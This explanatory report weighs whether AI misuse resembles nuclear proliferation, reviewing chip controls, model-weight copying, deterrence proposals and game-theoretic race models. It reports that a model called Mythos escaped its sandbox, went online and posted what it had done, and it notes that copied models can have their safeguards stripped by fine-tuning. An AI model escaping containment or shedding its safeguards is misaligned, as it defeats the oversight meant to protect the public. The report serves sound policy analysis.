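# Is AI Misuse Comparable to Nuclear Proliferation? The Evidence, and the Effect of Arms-Race Analogies on Risk Assessment

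## What is being compared: misuse, proliferation and arms races

People debating how governments should handle artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to nuclear weapons. Some have in mind the damage one person could do with a powerful AI system, while others are thinking of the contest between the United States and China to build the most capable one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison respond that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy like electricity or the internet, and that its misuse is a serious but bounded problem.

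AI misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. The term excludes accidents and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developers and users. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it, and nonproliferation policy tries to stop or slow that spread by restricting materials, equipment, knowledge or access. In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to one another. A technology race is the broader case, in which what they build is not itself a weapon. Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning they have beneficial and harmful applications.

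### How a state gets a nuclear weapon

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Its atoms split when neutrons strike them, releasing energy and more neutrons that can sustain a chain reaction. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a lack of this material is the main constraint on anyone who wants to build a bomb.

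Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a weapon needs. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical, so a state has to separate the two by their slight difference in mass, typically by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5%, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Most of the work is in the early stages of enrichment, because natural uranium holds some 142 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235, uranium at 20% holds four, and uranium at 90% holds about one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. Inspectors therefore worry about a stockpile at 20% or 60% because it is much closer to weapons grade than its percentage makes it seem.

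The other route uses a reactor, in which neutrons turn some of the uranium fuel into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then extracts the plutonium chemically. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the plant needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

A state that has the nuclear material still has to make a weapon. The Hiroshima bomb drove two pieces of enriched uranium together. The Nagasaki bomb used explosives to squeeze plutonium evenly from all sides, which is harder to engineer. The Arms Control Association lists the remaining stages: shaping the metal core, designing the non-nuclear parts, testing, and fitting the warhead to a bomb or missile.

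Producing the material for a nuclear weapon and designing the weapon can take very different amounts of time. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that in May 2025 US defence intelligence judged that Iran needed "probably less than one week" to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. In 2022, a State Department official had estimated that the remaining steps would take about a year. The one-week estimate depended on plants that Iran had spent decades building, so it doesn't show that enrichment is easy.

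### The treaty and the inspectors

The main legal barrier to proliferation is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). These states promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. All other parties promise not to acquire them and, in return, keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

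The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, checks that states keep their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear-weapon state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors verify that the declaration is correct and complete. Their threshold is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives it as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 for highly enriched uranium. Much of this work involves physical things that can be counted. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

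The IAEA cannot force a state to admit inspectors. Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, as the US Department of Energy (2021) explains, but governments decide how to respond. The agency also has no authority over how states protect their nuclear material from theft. Iran shows how much inspection depends on consent and on peace. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The treaty's review conference had deadlocked over Iran in May 2026, as Goodman (2026) recounts in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022.

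### How an AI capability comes to exist and spread

An advanced AI model also begins with a scarce physical input, specialised chips. Developers connect thousands of them, or hundreds of thousands for the most advanced models, and use them to process huge quantities of text and other data. During this training, the computers gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its answers. Engineers call the finished parameters weights. An analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists likens chips to fissile material because no model can be built without them, and puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's computing supply for AI at more than two-thirds.

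The process, however, produces a file containing the model's weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or an interface that lets other companies' software send requests. It can then watch for suspicious use, refuse requests and close accounts. If it instead publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the resulting open-weight model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that once a model runs on a user's own machine, outsiders can no longer detect misuse or enforce limits.

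A capability can also spread without release or theft, because other developers learn to reproduce it at lower cost. AI policy researcher Helen Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls steeply. She estimates that a task that once required a world-class computing cluster often becomes possible on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what is coming and can prepare.

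### Two framings, and people who mix them

Those who see AI as a race with existential stakes base their case on what the most advanced systems might do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They warn that a state could upset the balance of power by building such AI first, or provoke a war by trying. They also warn that terrorists could gain the equivalent of an expert hacker or virologist, and that developers might lose control of their own systems. To deter rival states, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state stands ready to sabotage any other's bid for AI dominance. Against terrorists, they propose nonproliferation through tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

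*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the opposing framing, in which AI misuse is a problem for ordinary institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of bioweapons is real. But they argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the criminal purpose lies in how the attacker combines many innocent-looking steps. They would therefore put the main defences at the points of attack, in email filters, software repair and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. The aim is resilience, society's ability to block, withstand and recover from attacks, whatever tools the attackers used. They think restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if a single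 barrier failed.

Much of the dispute depends on which future each side expects. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, and that some measures they favour, such as open release of models, could make one harder to control. They regard that danger as speculative. Someone who thinks it likely would have reason to favour nonproliferation instead.

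One can accept parts of both framings. Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists kill thousands or millions, and doubts that gradual adaptation would protect people from machines more capable than themselves. But Toner rejects long-term nonproliferation as an answer to misuse, because keeping a capability from terrorists once it runs on a laptop would require a government to watch nearly everyone. Toner finds export controls on chips more promising for a different purpose, limiting how many players can build the very largest systems. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, combines the framings differently, expecting AI to be governable in its typical effects and nuclear-like in its rare worst ones.

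### Four claims inside one comparison

"AI is like nuclear weapons" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The comparison can mean that an attack using AI could do as much harm as a nuclear explosion. This sense is closest to the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and executives listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. It sets a high bar. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, even a bomb that misfires could release the energy of about 1,000 tons of TNT and kill tens of thousands of people in a city.

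Claims about proliferation concern who gets a capability and how quickly. They compare a centrifuge plant with a downloadable model file, though the contrast is less sharp because AI also depends on chips, which are physical hardware.

One claim is that AI could be controlled the way nuclear weapons were, by guarding a scarce input, licensing its users and sending inspectors. Hatz notes proposals for an international AI body modeled on the IAEA. Horowitz and Kahn counter in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

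Finally, claims about rivalry liken the competition between the United States and China to the Cold War. Hatz found that scholars tend to avoid the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is not a specific weapon. Many prefer "technology race", while accepting that it may include an arms race in military AI. Rivals can still share an interest in keeping dangerous tools from third parties, a possibility that American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue explored in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

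Showing that AI is unlike nuclear weapons does not, on its own, show that it is safer, because the comparison can hold in some respects and fail in others. If AI matched nuclear weapons in severity but spread like ordinary software, the comparison would fail on spread and probably on control, and the world would be more dangerous than if the comparison had held in every respect.

### A formula for expected harm

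A simple formula helps to keep the claims apart:

expected yearly harm = number of actors with access × chance that each attempts an attack in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The numbers below are invented and describe no real technology.

| | Few actors, huge weapon | Many actors, weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Actors with access | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that each attempts an attack in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
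| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 1% |
| Deaths per success | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Expected deaths per year | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The totals match, but the policies that would reduce them differ. Nonproliferation limits the number of actors, and when there are only ten, keeping out an eleventh matters a great deal. Deterrence and policing lower the chance of an attempt. With a million actors, better defences may be more practical, because halving the success rate would save 2,500 lives a year without anyone having to find the attackers first. The offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, mainly affects the success rate and the harm per successful attack.

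AI would cause only part of the harm in the right-hand column. Its share depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the other tools they already have. If the same million people would have succeeded in 0.8% of their attempts without AI, they would have killed 4,000 people a year anyway, and AI would account for the remaining 1,000. AI's share could be larger if it also drew in people who would otherwise never have tried.

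Multiplying averages can give a misleading estimate of total harm. If the people most eager to attack are also the least competent, the product overstates the harm. Attacks may also cluster, because one leaked model or newly discovered software flaw can set off many attempts in the same week. Hospitals and repair crews that could cope with ten incidents over a year might not cope with ten at once, so each would do more harm.

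Very large outliers are even harder to handle. In the left-hand column, a successful attack happens about once in 200 years, so there is a 78% chance of going fifty years without one, and such a record would be weak evidence of safety. If the worst case is the end of civilisation, an annual average is also a poor measure of the loss, because nobody would recover from it.

The formula leaves out harm that no one attempts to cause, such as loss of control over an AI system or a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm.

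Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk cannot draw on a set of similar past events, as car insurance estimates can, or on a precise model, as poker odds can, and that forecasters' personal judgements often differ by orders of magnitude. Multiplying the formula's four terms magnifies such disagreements. If each term is off by a factor of ten in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of ten thousand.

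## Arguments from how the two technologies work

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is, so much of the dispute over the nuclear comparison is about what it takes to make each technology and how each does damage.

### The case for the comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues say that comparing AI to electricity, ordinary software or the printing press leaves out its importance for national security. They group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which can strengthen a country but also kill on a vast scale. A model that can help researchers develop a vaccine might also help someone else design a pathogen.

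They compare advanced chips to uranium. Both are hard to produce, and the amount of computing power largely determines how capable a model is, much as the amount of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to build a model and its scores on standard tests. Under their plan, chip sellers would need licences that recorded every transfer, inspectors would check that chips were where the buyers said, and satellites would be used to find undeclared data centres.

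Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AI to give small groups powers that only states have had. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. They think a similar group guided by an AI model could do far more harm, especially with a pathogen, which reproduces and can spread from a small release into a pandemic. Their example of sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. In 2025 they wrote that only states or highly skilled operatives could mount such an attack, and that AI might change this.

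Part of that forecast has come true. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose language model. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the model, working on its own, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes engineers waking up to a complete, working exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into a system). Writing an exploit used to require rare skill, though it is only one part of an operation like Stuxnet, whose makers also had to understand the machinery they wanted to damage.

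### A technology with many uses

Horowitz and Kahn think the comparison fails partly because AI is so widely useful. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most important use in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in nearly every industry, and they expect many of its military uses to be tools such as decision support. They accept that a model might give a would-be terrorist dangerous knowledge, but see AI as one of several things that make dangerous weapons easier to acquire. Having more people with physics doctorates is another, and governments do not regulate doctorates like weapons. Horowitz and Kahn would model AI governance on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

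*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so a supplier can offer fuel on condition that the buyer does neither. The United States pursues arrangements of this kind with nearly 50 countries. The line between civilian and military use is less sharp than the paper suggests, because enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach bomb grade, but inspectors can still measure which side of the line a plant is on. They can't do this for AI, because a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

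AI's many uses do more to increase what is lost by restricting it than to reduce its danger. The essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk* points out that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Restricting it affects little else, while limits on AI chips could affect every industry that uses them.

The comparison with doctorates is weaker. It takes years to train a physicist, and a terrorist group would then have to recruit one. A thief can copy a model in far less time, and the copies can serve any number of people. The argument that AI is not a weapon is also less reassuring now that Mythos, a general-purpose model, can produce attack code.

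### Whether chips can stand in for uranium

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear nonproliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They argue that AI has no equivalent of uranium or plutonium. Chips come closest. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, while the American company NVIDIA dominates design. But Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up. They add that smugglers have already taken advanced chips into China and that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware.

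Much of the concentration has lasted so far. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%. It estimates NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market at 80–95%. In mid-2025 a US official said that the Chinese company Huawei could not make more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Huawei's target for 2026 was 600,000 of its top chip, according to *Compute AI Bubble or Bottleneck*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The same paper describes a remaining material gap between Huawei's systems and NVIDIA's for training leading models.

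Chips, like fissile material, are a scarce input that governments can count and restrict. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of fissile material can stay fixed because the physics of a chain reaction does not change, but the falling costs that Toner describes mean that a given AI capability requires fewer chips each year. If, to use invented figures, a dangerous capability took 100,000 chips this year and the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, about 400 chips would be enough after five years. A rule that covered only clusters of 10,000 chips or more would no longer apply to the capability after about two years.

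The 95% correlation does not resolve this problem, because last year's best model may not stay expensive even if more computing power reliably produces a better one. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls give governments a limited period of time, and that they then have to decide how to use it.

Chips could in one respect be easier to police than uranium, because manufacturers can build controls into them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip could work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks. They also suggest that it could stop working unless it regularly received a new cryptographic permission, though they accept that such measures would be imperfect. Chips also matter after training, because running a model takes hardware. A group with stolen weights and a handful of chips could run only a few copies.

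Controls on chips work best against someone trying to build a leading model. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend them for stopping terrorists, who would be more likely to open an account with an AI company or download a published model than to train their own. Controlling access to model weights probably does more to stop small groups than controlling chips.

### What copying changes

Hendrycks and colleagues compare published model weights to a published recipe for a biological weapon, since either is "irreversibly proliferated" once it is public. The nearest nuclear parallel is a leaked warhead design, but it is only a loose one, because whoever has the design still lacks fissile material, the main constraint on building a bomb. Published weights are the finished model, and running it requires only hardware. Someone who wanted to use the model to make a pathogen would still need a laboratory,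 materials and practical skill, so copying the weights removes one of several barriers.

Copying also makes the spread of AI harder to detect. Klyman and Piliero note that a state helping another with a nuclear programme may have to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders while intelligence agencies watch. A file of model weights can cross a border unnoticed. Satellites can still spot the large data centres where companies train leading models, so outsiders are more likely to notice someone building such a model than copying one. Whoever receives a copy can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen data.

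Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that AI companies could secure their weights against the most capable states. They ask instead for security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and rogue employees. They argue that publishing a dangerous model could be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make bioweapons. In this respect their plan resembles the NPT, which accepts that a few great powers have nuclear weapons and tries to keep them from everyone else.

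### Companies in place of governments

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies build most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two. More people therefore have a say in whether an AI capability spreads. Horowitz and Kahn argue that companies also have a commercial incentive to make their models widely available.

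Anthropic initially restricted access to Mythos, giving a version to dozens of organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair software flaws before attackers used them. IAPS calls this a differential access programme in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. A private company can evidently keep a capability scarce for a while without a treaty.

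The restriction lasted only until June 2026, when Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This was still a much smaller step than publishing the weights. But Anthropic cannot control what its competitors release. CFR cites reports that OpenAI was about six months behind, and *New Sages Unrivalled* predicts that actors hostile to the United States will match Mythos within a year or two, whatever nonproliferation scheme the government tries.

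Governments have also begun to take more control. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable infrastructure. Nuclear nonproliferation has a similar drawback, since it preserves the advantage of states that already have the bomb, but few industries need nuclear weapons.

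### Thresholds and degrees

A country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once. Horowitz and Kahn argue that even the oldest and crudest bomb has enormous consequences, and point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran, which did not yet have a bomb. They think AI's value rises with its performance, as with aircraft carriers, engines and electricity. Klyman and Piliero add that the advantages of AI do not level off, while those of nuclear weapons eventually do, because a state that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more warheads.

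Mythos mostly fits this view. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. A seven-month lead is valuable, but it is very different from being the only country with nuclear weapons.

Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could create a threshold by giving its maker a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues explain how this might happen. If an AI system could do the work of a world-class AI researcher at 100 times human speed, its developer could run 10,000 copies, which could then design their own successors. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A country that pulled ahead might learn to locate enemy submarines and mobile missile launchers,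 or to shoot down any missiles fired in return. Its rivals' nuclear weapons might then no longer deter it, which MAIM is meant to prevent.

Such a threshold would differ from the nuclear one. A state that gets the bomb late still gets a deterrent, as North Korea did, but with self-improving AI, most of the benefit might go to whoever crossed the threshold first. If so, rivals would have even more reason to race than they had with nuclear weapons.

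Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would have this effect. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, testing a drug on people takes time, however capable the system that proposed it. This argument does not depend on when self-improvement arrives. They also thought that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, which now looks wrong, since AI writes most of the leading developers' code. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance of self-improving AI by 2028.

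Forecasters and writers at the AI Futures Project expect those limits to matter less. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they point out that AI companies can use their own new models immediately, so slow adoption by hospitals and courts would not hold up AI research. They agree that progress will be continuous, but add that continuous change can still be dangerously steep. On this view, a country could gain a decisive lead within a year or two even if Horowitz and Kahn are right that AI's value grows by degrees.

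The size of that lead depends partly on how far performance can improve beyond the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They thought good human forecasters were already near the limit of what anyone can predict. The AI Futures Project saw no reason to place the limit at the human level. The Forecasting Research Institute has since found that AI systems outperform the median member of the public and are closing in on the best human forecasters. To refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, AI would have to clearly outperform those forecasters.

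Narayanan and Kapoor also call a catastrophic loss of control over AI "speculative", unlike nuclear war. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Astronomers then settled the question with more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers might likewise find that the AI risk is zero, while no amount of measurement would settle whether a nuclear war will happen.

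The AI Futures Project replies that estimates for nuclear war are not much firmer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Nuclear weapons exist and superintelligence does not, so the risk from superintelligence may turn out to be zero. But it may also turn out to be large, and astronomers took the asteroid YR4 seriously while its risk was still uncertain.

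### How the harm happens

A nuclear explosion kills directly, through blast, heat and radiation, whereas an AI system has to act through something else, such as a pathogen, a computer network or a person who believes a lie. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between an AI capability and its effect on society, with many points where people can intervene. In a phishing attack, for example, the attacker has to find a target, write a convincing message, get it past the email filter, persuade the victim to respond, and then reach something valuable through the stolen account.

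Building a nuclear weapon and misusing AI both take a long series of steps. Most of the nuclear steps, such as enrichment and design, come before the weapon exists, whereas many of the steps in AI misuse come after someone has built the model. This is a good reason to put more of the defences against AI misuse at the later stages.

A long chain of steps does not guarantee safety, however. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one. The whole attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at every step to 80%, it succeeds about 33% of the time, more than ten times as often. Defenders could bring that back down to about 4% by cutting the chance at just one step to 10%. These figures are invented, and real attackers can try again after a failure, so the example only illustrates how strongly changes at each step can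 compound.

Indirect harm can also be large. Once a contagious pathogen is loose, it can spread without any further skill from the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a cyberattack in which hackers make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Defenders could stop such an attack at several points, but would have much less influence over the damage afterwards.

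In discussing where to intervene, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model receives only innocent-looking requests. This fits phishing well, but the AI system Mythos weakens the argument for more complex attacks. CSIS reports that Mythos chained several software flaws together into sophisticated attacks. When one system carries out most of an attack, the company running it has more evidence of what the user is trying to do. An attacker could still divide the work among several accounts, or use an open-weight model that nobody is monitoring.

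Their guide also places AI's risks at deployment rather than development. Yet CFR reports that Mythos escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, connected to the internet and posted details of what it had done. The model was not on general release when Anthropic disclosed this. The escape was a loss of control rather than misuse, but it shows that keeping a model off the market does not remove every risk.

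The AI Futures Project objects more broadly to relying on defences at the later stages. Spam filters and good passwords work against ordinary criminals, who will not spend a government's resources on one victim, but they would do little against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. The AI Futures Project expects a hostile superintelligence to be more like Mossad. Its argument is about AI acting on its own, but it would also apply to misuse if AI gave ordinary criminals the abilities of an intelligence agency. Defenders would have AI too, so the outcome would depend on which side used it better and how quickly defenders could repair their systems.

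### Nuclear power and nuclear winter

Some critics compare AI to nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor, who leave military AI out of their analysis, think this is the right comparison for accidents involving otherwise harmless AI applications. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but not to build nuclear power stations. The harm from an accident fell mainly on the country where it happened, and a public backlash limited the industry in many countries. They therefore see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by neglecting AI safety.

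Hendrycks and colleagues note that the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive contamination beyond Soviet borders. A software failure could cross borders more easily, because people in many countries use the same models. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a flaw in a widely used model could affect every application built on it.

People can also adopt AI much faster than a country can build reactors, and without needing permission. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they mostly did so without their institutions' involvement. When the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, its owner took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept using it. That failure was much smaller than a reactor accident, but the response showed little sign of the kind of backlash that restrained nuclear power.

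Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack prefer to compare AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. In *Today's AI Threat* (2024), published by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), they criticise attempts to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, because they fear such attempts will revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. They think AI disrupts global systems, with effects that cascade in uncertain ways. Their examples are disinformation that spreads distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken democratic debate.

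This comparison concerns how harm from AI would unfold more than how severe it would be, since a nuclear winter could kill more people than the explosions that caused it. Even in how the harm unfolds, the two are only loosely alike, because a nuclear winter would follow from a war that someone chose to fight, while many of AI's social effects build up from ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide supports the point about uncertainty more than the particular examples. It notes that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised, while harms from AI companions and flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise. Since Mythos, a gradual cascade also seems a less adequate description of the near-term danger, because someone with such a model could attack computer networks suddenly.

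### The features side by side

A difference from nuclear weapons can make AI misuse easier or harder to prevent, so the table separates the two questions.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Supports the comparison? | Effect on preventing misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Fissile material, in an amount that physics sets | Advanced chips, with fewer required for a given capability each year | Partly | Helps to slow new leading models, but does less about older capabilities |
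| Copying | A design can leak, but every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone with the weights can copy them at almost no cost | No | Makes prevention much harder |
| Detectability | Plants and shipments leave physical signs | Large data centres are visible, but file transfers are easy to hide | Partly | Makes construction easier to detect than spread |
| Threshold | A first bomb changes a state's position at once | Value rises by degrees, though superintelligence might give the first holder a lasting lead | Not at present | Gives defenders time to adapt, unless progress becomes very fast |
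| Directness of harm | The explosion itself kills | Harm passes through a pathogen, a network or a person | No | Gives defenders more places to block an attack, though AI may help the attacker at several steps |
| Private or state control | Governments build and hold the weapons | Companies build most leading models, and governments are tightening control | No | Cuts both ways: companies can restrict access quickly, but have commercial reasons to widen it |

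## Formal models of technology races and deterrence

A government that fears falling behind a rival may deploy an AI system before it is safe. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, to work out when this temptation is strongest. They specify the players, the choices available to each, and how much each player values every outcome. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

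Most of these models are about accidents and loss of control, which are more likely when developers rush. They apply less directly to misuse, though a developer in a hurry may also release an AI model with weak safeguards or fail to protect its weights from theft.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

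A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, and that both know the leader is ahead by Δ (delta) in capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the trailing team values that outcome at 1 − e. The trailing team is indifferent when

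s − Δ = s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s = Δ/e. If the leader took more precautions than this, its rival would gain by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The trailing team would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win. Winning that way would be worth 0.2, the same as standing back (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader chooses s = 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. The model is stark enough that if the teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

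Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over different possible capabilities. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a 42% chance of disaster. Adding three teams raises it to 67%, while halving the enmity between the original two instead lowers it to 23%.

Those figures assume that every team knows every capability. If each of the two teams knew only its own, the risk would be 33%, and if neither knew even that, it would be zero. Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows the race is close has the most to gain from skimping on safety. However, making capabilities public can reduce the risk when enmity is low and skill matters little. The model also does not allow the teams to make agreements, so it leaves out the main benefit of nuclear inspections, which is that each side can check the other's promises.

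### How beliefs enter the risk

Enmity depends partly on how rivals see each other. In the example above, raising e from 0.25 to 0.5 tripled the chance of disaster with no change in the technology. Politicians' race rhetoric could therefore make a disaster more likely if it persuades a country that a rival's victory would be intolerable. Experiments could test whether it does.

But e measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so it falls if people come to think a disaster would be worse than they had thought. Describing AI as a contest with an enemy should therefore raise e, while describing it as a threat to human survival should lower it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes AI in both ways.

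Mistakes about the size of a lead also affect the risk. If the leader in the first example thought it was ahead by only 0.1, it would choose s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%. American officials made a more extreme error of this kind in the late 1950s, when they feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

### When safety research and close races raise the risk

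*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can wait and learn, unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. It examines when these states will deploy a technology before they know how to minimise its risks. The shared dangers it considers include uncontrolled proliferation, which brings the model closer to misuse. For instance, criminals might get hold of an AI cyberweapon that a state had rushed to deploy.

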